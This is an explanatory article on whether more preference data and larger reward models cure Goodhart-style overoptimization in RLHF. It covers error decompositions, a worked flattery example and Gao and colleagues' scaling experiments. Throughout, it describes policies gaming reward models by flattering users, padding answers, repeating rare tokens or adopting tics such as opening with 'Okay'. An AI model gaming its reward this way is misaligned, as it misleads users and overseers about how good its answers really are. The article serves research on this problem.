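# Do more data and larger reward models cure Goodhart effects the way they cure overfitting?

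## What are overfitting and proxy overoptimization, and why might one cure serve both?

In both overfitting and proxy overoptimization, a system can keep scoring better on a measure while getting worse at the task behind it. Overfitting happens when a statistical model fits the random quirks of a limited data set along with the real pattern, and the standard cure is more data. Proxy overoptimization happens when people cannot measure what they want and optimize a measurable stand-in (a proxy) so hard that it keeps rising after what they want has begun to decline. It is a form of Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

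Developers of language models face the proxy problem whenever they train a chatbot on human feedback. There is no formula for a good answer, so a neural network trained on people's choices scores the chatbot's answers. Some researchers regard the resulting problem as ordinary overfitting. If they are right, it should fade as developers collect more feedback and train larger networks to predict that feedback. Others think part of the network's error has a different cause and would remain no matter how much feedback developers collected or how large they made the network.

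### Overfitting in a small example

Suppose a tank of water warms by exactly one degree a minute, and somebody measures it after one, two and three minutes with a thermometer that reads one degree too high or too low at random. The true temperatures are 1, 2 and 3 degrees above the start, but the thermometer shows 2, 1 and 4. The best straight line through these measurements has a mean squared error of 0.89 against them, but only 0.11 against the true temperatures. A parabola has one more adjustable number, so it can pass through all three points and reproduce the thermometer's mistakes exactly. Its error on the training data (the measurements used for the fit) drops to zero, while its error against the true temperatures rises to 1.

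More data helps because random mistakes cancel when averaged, even if nobody knows which measurements were wrong. With a hundred measurements at each of the three times, the averages are typically off by a tenth of a degree, and a parabola through them has an expected squared error of about 0.01. This kind of error, which exists only because the data are finite, is called sampling error.

If the thermometer instead always reads one degree too high, a million measurements give a very precise curve that is one degree too high, and new measurements from the same thermometer match it. Much of the dispute is about whether the network that scores chatbot answers is more like this thermometer or the first one.

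### From preference labels to an optimized policy

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to imitate example answers. Second, they draw pairs of responses from that model and ask people which response in each pair is better. They use these labels, called preference comparisons, to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Third, they optimize the policy, the model that writes the answers, to raise that number.

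The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form used by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the probability that a labeler prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta\big)},$$

where $r$ is the reward of a response to the given prompt and $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. With $\beta = 1$, two equally good responses give a coin flip, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to the choices that people actually made.

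The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing. A reward model that scored every response too high by the same amount, like the second thermometer, would therefore do no harm. An error that favors one sort of response over another is harmful. If labelers reliably pick the longer of two equally useful answers, length raises $r$ just as a real merit would, and the formula has no term that separates the two.

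The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy. In each round, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

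"Too far" needs a unit, and the field uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier they have become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the value has a closed form,

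$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original policy. To see why, rank all responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's place in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-$n$ makes that response $n\,u^{\,n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the winning responses. The factor is $n$ for the very best response, which gives the $\log n$, and the subtracted term accounts for winners that rank somewhat below the top. The divergence is 1.4 nats for ten samples and about 6 for a thousand. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 samples, which gives only about 10 nats.

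KL divergence, in nats, is the measure of optimization pressure here. Gao and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL is useful for comparing runs of the same method but of little use for comparing different methods.

Experimenters need the true reward to tell whether optimizing against a proxy does harm, but collecting enough human judgments to measure it is expensive. Gao and his co-authors replaced the humans with a fixed reward model. This model labels the comparisons used to train the proxy, and later scores the optimized policy to give the gold reward. In this setup, overoptimization is the range in which the proxy score rises while the gold reward falls.

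### The argument for a single cure

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, described the parallel between overfitting and proxy overoptimization in a 2022 essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. A developer who wants a classifier to do well on unseen images cannot train on those images, so the developer uses a different training set and usually optimizes a smooth loss function instead of accuracy. The training set and the loss are both proxies. Improving performance on them also improves performance on the goal for a while, then stops helping, and further training often makes performance on the goal worse in absolute terms. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law. He treats overfitting as the model case and finds the same pattern in school testing, bonuses paid per scientific publication, and the brain's reward circuits.

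The parallel is attractive because overfitting has known remedies. He lists training on examples that better resemble the situation of use, penalizing extreme solutions, injecting noise, stopping training early, and using either a much smaller or a much larger model. To illustrate the last two, he fits ten data points with models of 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters. The smallest model cannot fit every point and draws a smooth approximation. The ten-parameter model can just fit them all, but only by swinging wildly between them. The largest passes through every point and stays smooth. He writes that simply adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning.

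This is the most concrete form of the optimistic view, and the behavior of neural networks gives it real support. But Sohl-Dickstein claims less than some readers of his essay might. The first remedy he lists is a better proxy, not more samples of the same one. He also calls it a terrible idea to repair institutions by making them blindly better at pursuing misaligned goals, and adds that the extra-capacity remedy may offer no comfort for a sufficiently strong AI system.

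Gao and his co-authors remark in their discussion of related work that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes performance on samples outside that set. In their experiments, more comparisons and larger reward models reduced the damage from overoptimization, which gives limited support to the optimistic view that the same remedies work for both problems.

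A blunter version appears in the comments under *Tests make creating AI hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter writes that "Overfitting is the same thing as goodhart's law". Another replies that Goodhart's law is broader, because although one of its mechanisms resembles overfitting, its standard examples also include adversaries who try to break the measure, and overfitting involves no such adversaries. A further comment equates over-optimizing a proxy with overfitting and relies on a test set to detect it.

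The test-set argument is sound if the test set records what the developer wants. If it holds more labels of the same kind from the same labelers, it will expose sampling error but miss other errors, such as any biases the labelers consistently show.

### Why a special case may not settle the general one

"Overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law" means that every instance of overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law. There may be other Goodhart effects that aren't overfitting, and a cure for overfitting may not work on them.

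Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting from proxy overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, and both scores measure the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning a high reward-model score, on new prompts as well as old, but Lambert writes that "the metric itself was never quite right."

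His distinction becomes clearer when we separate the two fits in RLHF. The reward model is fitted to a finite set of labels, and it can overfit them in the textbook sense. The policy is then fitted to the reward model, and at this stage scores are not scarce, because the reward model can grade any number of new responses. But more grading by the same reward model corrects none of its errors. Anyone who holds the overfitting view therefore has to claim that the reward model's errors are mostly the kind that more labels or more parameters remove.

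Lambert doubts that one cure serves both, and calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is a learned model. This seems too quick, since a learned model whose error went to zero would pose no such problem, and whether the error does go to zero is what is in dispute. His own examples support both views. Some policies repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly, and more labels might well remove that error. Others write long, confident answers, which may be what the labelers in fact chose. He grants that researchers don't yet know which training errors produce the familiar failures.

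The timing of overoptimization is a further but limited clue to its cause. Overfitting often sets in when training repeats the same examples many times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimization can begin before training has gone through its data even once, and takes this as a sign that the problem is intrinsic to learning from preferences. An early start rules out memorization through repetition, but it doesn't rule out sampling error, because a model can go wrong from having too few labels even if it sees each one only once.

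A more serious obstacle is that, in the standard procedure, the labels come from people comparing responses written by the starting policy, and optimization then changes what the policy writes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised training with a different loss, because the policy keeps producing new material for the reward model to judge. The *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* paper argues that because of this shift, even unlimited training data may not lead standard RLHF to the best policy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) locate an earlier obstacle in the objective. Even training that satisfied the objective perfectly would not make up for what the developers failed to express in it.

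### Four mechanisms

The broader class has a standard taxonomy. Garrabrant (2017) proposed it in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) refined it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Garrabrant gives each mechanism a short example about height and basketball. Height is the proxy in every example except the causal one, where it is the goal.

- Regressional: choosing by the proxy also chooses for the noise in it, so a random person seven feet tall will probably play less well than the best player, who is shorter.
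- Extremal: very high proxy values occur in unusual circumstances where the old relation no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so raising one need not raise the other, just as practicing basketball makes nobody taller.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims learns which proxy is in use and manipulates it, for instance by lying about his height.

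Sampling error does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Picking the response with the most favorable error is regressional. Garrabrant, however, classifies many overfitting failures as extremal, and the 2018 paper explains that a relation learned from too few observations may hold roughly in the familiar region but fail outside it. The same paper says extremal failures can also come from a change of regime. Its example is wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, an error that more measurements on calm days would not reveal.

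The difference matters because regressional error by itself produces no decline. Gao and his co-authors work through the case in which the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Of every point gained on the proxy, the expected true gain is the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and true quality vary equally, half of each point gained on the proxy is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but true quality never declines. A decline means that either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved. Gao and his co-authors attribute the decline in their own experiments mainly to extremal failures. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original law was about the regressional kind at all, since including it makes the class very broad. Excluding it would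 remove the purest form of random error from Goodhart's law and weaken the similarity to overfitting.

### Three things "dissolve" could mean

People who say that scale will solve the problem may mean any of three things. Here $K$ is optimization pressure, and both the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model grow.

- (a) The gap closes. At any fixed $K$, the difference between the policy's proxy reward and its true reward shrinks to zero.
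- (b) The peak recedes. The value of $K$ at which true reward starts to decline moves outward without limit.
- (c) The peak disappears. With some finite amount of data and some finite model, true reward never declines, however large $K$ becomes.

If (a) holds and extra pressure keeps raising the proxy score by a worthwhile amount, then (b) follows, because at every fixed pressure the true reward ends up tracking a rising proxy. The converse is false. In the normal-noise case above there is no decline, so (c) is true even for a small data set, yet a gap remains as long as there is any noise. Neither (a) nor (b) implies (c), because every finite set of labels could still have a breaking point, even if adding labels moves that point further away. For a developer who knows roughly where the point lies and stops short of it, (b) may be enough, but it is less reassuring if the pressure grows as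 fast as the data.

Claim (c) is very demanding when taken literally. Aouad and co-authors cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" proxies, those for which no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Outside trivial cases, such a proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Claim (c) requires somewhat less, since it concerns only the policies that an optimizer actually passes through, but a finite set of noisy labels is weak support even for that.

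We can't use average accuracy to decide between (b) and (c) either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which describes how often very large errors occur. Long tails favor the harmful outcome. Two reward models with the same typical error can therefore behave quite differently under heavy optimization.

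All three claims also leave the "true reward" unspecified. In an experiment with a gold reward, the labels are right by construction, so a closing gap shows that the proxy has come to match its labeler, but not that the labeler matches what people want. Gao and his co-authors say the main limitation of their study is that it does not capture this second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and human intent.

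## Which parts of a reward model's error can more data or a larger model remove?

A reward model can misjudge a response for four reasons: it learned from too few labels, the network is too simple to represent the labelers' rule, the labels hardly included responses of that kind, or the labelers preferred the wrong thing. More labels of the same kind fix the first problem, and a larger network fixes the second. Neither corrects the labelers' mistakes, and both improve judgments of rarely labeled kinds of response only slowly or by luck. Under heavy optimization, a reward model that accurately copies a mistaken labeling rule can even do more harm than one that copies it roughly.

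### Four kinds of error

Let $V$ be the true value of a response and $L$ the score that would reproduce the labelers' choices if they judged every possible pair many times. The fitted reward model is $\hat r$. Two imaginary models of the same size help to divide its error. One, $r_{\text{data}}$, learns from unlimited labels on the kinds of response in the data set. The other, $r_{\text{all}}$, learns from unlimited labels on every kind of response. Then

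$$\hat r - V = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_{\text{data}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{data}} - r_{\text{all}})}_{\text{coverage gap}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{all}} - L)}_{\text{capacity error}} + \underbrace{(L - V)}_{\text{label–intent gap}}.$$

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is exact. Nobody can measure all four terms for a real reward model, but the decomposition shows which terms each remedy can reduce.

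*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bounds the sampling error, which is the gap between the network fitted to a finite set of comparisons and the best version of the same network. The basic bound assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't cover errors that arise because the network is too simple or the labelers are wrong.

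Capacity error remains when no setting of the network's weights can express the labelers' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly separates approximation theory, which covers the functions a network can represent, from generalization theory, which covers why a trained network does well on data outside its training sample.

A coverage gap occurs when optimization produces responses unlike the labeled ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a data set in which longer answers are always better. Even if every label is correct, a reward model may wrongly infer that length is good without limit, when extra words add nothing beyond some length that the data never reach. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that several different reward functions can fit the same feedback even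 with infinite data, so the data alone can't determine which one training should pick.

The label–intent gap is in the labels themselves. Casper and colleagues describe a case with two types of action, where labelers always see that type A is worth 1. They recognize type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but judge it worthless in the other 60% because they overlook its merit. A therefore wins 60% of pairwise comparisons, even though B is worth at least 4 on average. Going from a thousand labels to a million would make the estimate of that 60% much more precise, but A would still win most comparisons.

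Overlong answers can arise because the reward model extrapolated badly from good labels or because labelers favor length. Labeling very long answers would correct the bad extrapolation, but if labelers favor length, the new labels would reinforce that bias.

The table shows what each lever does to each kind of error.

| | More labels of the same kind | A larger model | Labels on new kinds of response | A better labeling process |
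|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Shrinks it toward zero | May raise or lower it | Shrinks it for those kinds | Fewer random mistakes per label |
| Capacity error | No effect | Shrinks it | No effect | No direct effect |
| Coverage gap | Shrinks it slowly, as rare responses turn up | May extrapolate better, with no guarantee | Closes it for the kinds labeled | No effect |
| Label–intent gap | Teaches it more precisely | Can teach it more fully | No effect if labelers judge the same way | Shrinks it |

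Filling a coverage gap is harder than the table may suggest, because someone has to know which responses are missing. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counseling chatbot against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. When they retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, optimization still raised its score while lowering quality. The result doesn't show whether the psychologists slightly favored such openings or the reward model learned a chance pattern in the data.

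Other papers divide the problem differently, sometimes using the same terms for different errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses "sampling error" for the error from training the policy on finitely many prompts and sampled responses, which more preference labels would not reduce. Casper and colleagues sort problems by training stage and by whether better methods could address them within RLHF. They class careless mistakes by labelers as tractable, but misgeneralization from correct labels and the ease of misleading human judges as fundamental.

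### Why random noise alone produces no decline

The case for more data is strongest when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues' formula for the share of a proxy gain that is real can then be derived in a few lines.

Measure the true reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ from their averages, so that the proxy is $\hat X = X + Z$. Define

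$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

and split the true reward into $b\hat X$ and a remainder $X - b\hat X$. The covariance of the remainder with the proxy is $\mathrm{Var}(X) - b\,[\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)]$, which is zero. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the proxy score carries no information about the remainder, whose average is zero. Hence

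$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = b\,\hat x, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{true gain} = b \times \text{proxy gain}.$$

Because $b$ is positive and the same at every score, choosing a higher-scoring response always raises the expected true reward, however much optimization has already been applied. In this setting, more data does cure Goodhart effects the way it cures overfitting, because more labels reduce $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ and bring $b$ closer to 1. If reward and noise start with equal variance and ten times the labels cut the noise variance to a tenth, the expected share of each score gain that is true reward rises from 50% to 91%.

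*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a Bayesian estimate shrinks a noisy score toward the typical value. But *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n depends on scores only through their ranking, which stays the same when every score shrinks by the same fraction. Such shrinkage changes only the predicted quality of the chosen response. Shrinkage can change which response is chosen only if some scores are noisier than others.

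The absence of a decline does not depend on true reward being normal. With independent normal noise and a bounded true reward of any distribution, Gui and colleagues find that the expected true reward rises with the score at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward} \mid \text{score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which can't be negative. They prove the same direction for all log-concave noise, a class whose tails fall off at least exponentially. At the edge of this class is Laplace noise, with exactly exponential tails, and there the true reward levels off without falling. Heavier tails can bring it back down to the average, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also proves under somewhat different conditions.

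Normally distributed noise can make true reward decline if the noise varies in size across responses. If the scores of bad responses are much noisier than those of good ones, the very highest scores belong mostly to bad responses with large positive errors. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with true rewards between about −1.7 and 1.7, the true reward from best-of-n fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak and ended below that of random choice. If the noise comes from sampling error, more labels should shrink it and so postpone the decline.

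*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies a goal and an error that are normally distributed and correlated with each other, and proves that optimizing the proxy still improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error does. In the formula above, the numerator becomes $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ plus the covariance of goal and error, and the denominator becomes the variance of the whole proxy. A strongly negative covariance can make the fraction negative, but then the goal falls from the start. The relation is a straight line in either case, so the goal can't rise and then fall. A label–intent gap can produce that pattern by making the relation curved.

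### A worked example with flattery

Suppose each response has a quality $Q$ and an amount of flattery $S$. They are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Labelers like both equally, so they reward

$$L = Q + S.$$

The true value of a response is

$$V = Q - \tfrac{1}{4}S^2.$$

A slight shift from an ordinary tone toward either flattery or rudeness does little harm, but a large shift does a lot. The average of $S^2$ is 1, so random responses have an average value of −¼. All gains below are relative to that average.

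The fitted proxy is $P = L + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal and independent of $Q$ and $S$. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so it is 2 with 1,000 labels, 0.2 with 10,000, and zero with unlimited labels. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the chosen response's proxy score exceeds the average. A larger $z$ means more optimization pressure.

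With unlimited labels the proxy is $L$ itself. Its variance is 2, so a response $z$ standard deviations up has $L = l = 1.414z$. Quality and flattery contribute equally to $L$, so each averages $l/2$ at this score, and each keeps a variance of ½. The average of $S^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance, $l^2/4 + ½$. The expected value is therefore $l/2 - l^2/16 - 1/8$, and its gain over the baseline is

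$$\frac{l}{2} - \frac{l^2}{16} + \frac{1}{8}, \qquad l = 1.414z.$$

The gain peaks at $l = 4$, or $z = 2.83$, where it is $2 - 1 + 0.125 = 1.125$.

With 1,000 labels the proxy has variance $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ and standard deviation 2, so the chosen response scores $2z$. Quality accounts for a quarter of the proxy's variance, and its expected value is a quarter of the score, $z/2$. The same is true of flattery, which keeps a variance of ¾. The gain is

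$$\frac{z}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{z^2}{4}+\frac{3}{4}\right) + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{z}{2} - \frac{z^2}{16} + \frac{1}{16}.$$

It peaks at $z = 4$, where it is 1.06. The same steps give the results for other amounts of data.

| Labels | Gain at z = 2 | Gain at z = 4 | Gain at z = 5 | Peak at z = | Gain at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 9.38 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.06 |
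| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.97 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 2.83 | 1.125 |

More data helps at $z = 2$, where unlimited labels give a gain of 1.04, compared with 0.81 for 1,000 labels. At $z = 5$ more data hurts, and the gain is 0.54 with unlimited labels and 1.00 with 1,000. The two gains are equal near $z = 3.6$.

The reversal happens because a noisy proxy spends part of the selection on noise instead of on quality and flattery. At $z = 5$, the responses picked by the 1,000-label proxy have an average flattery of 2.5, compared with 3.5 for the perfect copy of the labelers' rule. Raising quality and flattery together helps only while both are below 2. Beyond that, the growing penalty on flattery outweighs the added quality. With a more precise proxy, both reach 2 sooner and then rise past it faster.

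Here the peak comes at lower optimization pressure as data increases, which contradicts the claim that more data moves the peak outward without limit. Noisy labels are still not desirable, because a developer with unlimited labels who stops at the right moment gains 1.125, more than 1,000 labels can give at any pressure. The extra data do harm only if the developer keeps optimizing past the peak, believing that a better reward model can always bear more pressure.

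Best-of-n shows roughly how much search these values of $z$ represent. The highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution averages at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. By that bound, reaching $z = 2.83$ takes at least 55 samples and reaching $z = 4$ takes almost 3,000. It actually takes a few hundred samples to reach $z = 2.83$, about twenty thousand to reach $z = 4$, and roughly two million to reach $z = 5$. Variation in the top score between batches lowers these best-of-n gains by at most about 0.03.

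The same effect occurs in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as well as in best-of-n. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(P/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In this example, that raises average quality and average flattery by $1/\lambda$ each. The gain is $1/\lambda - 1/(4\lambda^2)$, which peaks at 1 when $\lambda = 1/2$. The policy reaches this peak at a KL divergence of 8 nats with 1,000 labels and 4 nats with unlimited labels, so better data again halves how far the policy can move before the gain starts to fall.

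### Changing the labelers or the network

Now suppose the labelers are right, so $V = L$. The true gain is exactly $z$ with 1,000 labels and $1.414z$ with unlimited labels, and neither curve has a peak. At $z = 5$, the gain measured by the 1,000-label proxy is 10, but the true gain is 5, as the formula predicts when reward and noise have equal variance. With unlimited labels, all of the measured gain is real, so data removes the entire problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that, in best-of-n with any policy and any $n$, no reward model does better than one that ranks every response correctly. It also shows that in reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy than a less accurate one.

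A reward model too small to represent flattery can produce a larger expected gain than one that learns the labelers' full rule. Suppose the labelers still reward $Q + S$, but the small network can detect only quality, $Q$. With unlimited labels, it ranks responses by quality alone, and the expected gain is $z$, or 5 at $z = 5$. A larger network that reproduces the labelers' rule perfectly is better by the usual standard because it predicts their choices more accurately. But its expected gain at $z = 5$ is only 0.54, because it also learns to reward flattery.

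This is luck, so it doesn't justify using small reward models. If the network could detect only flattery and not quality, its gain would be $(1 - z^2)/4$, which is −0.75 at $z = 2$. Capacity error helps or hurts depending on which features the network misses, and a developer usually can't choose those features.

Changing the labels raises the peak gain much more than adding labels does. If better instructions halved their taste for flattery, the labelers would reward $Q + S/2$. With unlimited labels, the gain would then peak at $z = 8.9$ instead of 2.83, and the peak would rise from 1.125 to 4.05. Going from 1,000 labels to infinitely many with the original labelers raised the peak by only 0.06.

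### Which assumptions produce these results

The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show how large the label–intent gap is in practice. The gain declines because of the $S^2/4$ penalty. If flattery were useless but harmless, so that $V = Q$, the gain with unlimited labels would be $0.71z$ and would never fall, because the labelers' taste for flattery would only waste some of the optimization.

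A published model with a similar structure makes the same point. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is the probability that a response is acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature rewarded in the preference data, and $\alpha$ measures how well aligned the reward is. In his formula for the optimized policy, the spurious feature contributes a factor that depends on how $s$ varies with $q$. If the two are independent, the factor is the same for every response and cancels, so optimization still raises acceptability. The policy gets worse in his model only if high $s$ tends to come with low $q$ among the responses it can produce. The flattery example has no such dependence and instead makes extreme flattery harmful in itself.

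The example also assumes that labelers always prefer more flattery. Real people might enjoy one compliment but dislike ten in a row. If they did, $L$ would turn downward at high $S$ as well, and enough labels on very flattering responses would teach the reward model to stop rewarding more flattery. The only error that remains with enough labels is the error labelers themselves still make on the responses the optimizer finds. How far real labelers share such errors is an empirical question.

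The example also assumes that the noise is equally large for every response. In practice, a reward model is likely to be least reliable where its training data has the fewest labels. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 responses, but only about one response in 32,000 scores above $z = 4$, so the 1,000-label model would probably have been trained on nothing like the responses at its own peak. Because the example omits this coverage gap, its figures for small data sets at high pressure are probably too favorable.

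Gui and colleagues tested whether best-of-n performance eventually starts to fall as n grows. They used public pools of 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, and judged the chosen answers by objective correctness. Downturns were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. This is reassuring for selection among a few dozen candidates, but it is weak evidence about stronger optimization. In the flattery example, the best of 32 has a $z$ of only about 2.1, where the gain is still rising and more labels still help.

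## Does a larger reward model remove overoptimization when the labels are correct?

With correct labels, a larger reward model usually lets optimization go further before quality declines, and quality peaks higher, but size alone has not reliably prevented the decline. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which a fixed gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores. These experiments have no label–intent gap, only sampling error, capacity error and coverage gaps, so they are where a larger reward model should be most likely to prevent overoptimization.

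### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) as their gold model. It came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contain no random mistakes. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They dropped two even smaller models that did barely better than chance.

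They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning (PPO, with no KL penalty). They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M proxy, the best of ten answers was "A sponge," which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages that the experimenters analyzed. But the example shows that "correct" in this setting means whatever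 the 6B model outputs, even where most people would pick the sponge.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The experimenters looked for a formula that gives the gold reward $R$ at each level of optimization pressure. They measured pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they found

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

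In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward would grow without overoptimization, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains diminish. Each combination of proxy and optimization method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It peaks where the slope is zero, at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{with gold reward} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

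At twice that distance the reward is back to zero, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than the starting policy's. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which is zero at

$$d = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

At the peak, $\log d$ equals $\alpha/\beta - 1$, so the bracket in the formula reduces to $\beta$ and the reward is $\beta d$. The reward returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

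Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, it multiplies the distance by $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the old value, and the height by half that factor. The table uses invented values of $\beta$, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Method | β | Peak distance d | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
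| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20 | 403 | 5.0 |

A more distant peak is safer when the optimization method needs more computation to reach it. Halving $\beta$ moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 25 nats, which raises the number of samples needed to reach it from about 1,400 to about 200 billion, so nobody would ever see the decline. Reinforcement learning can reach a distant peak far more easily. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The peak in the last row is 7.4 times as far away as the one above it, so a developer would reach it with roughly 7.4 times as much training.

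The best-of-n formula has passed a test on new data. The experimenters chose it when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They count this as a true advance prediction because they fixed the form of the curve before collecting the new data. The new runs used up to sixty times as many samples but extended $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the lower part of each run and checked it against the rest, which is a weaker test because they had chosen the form after seeing full runs.

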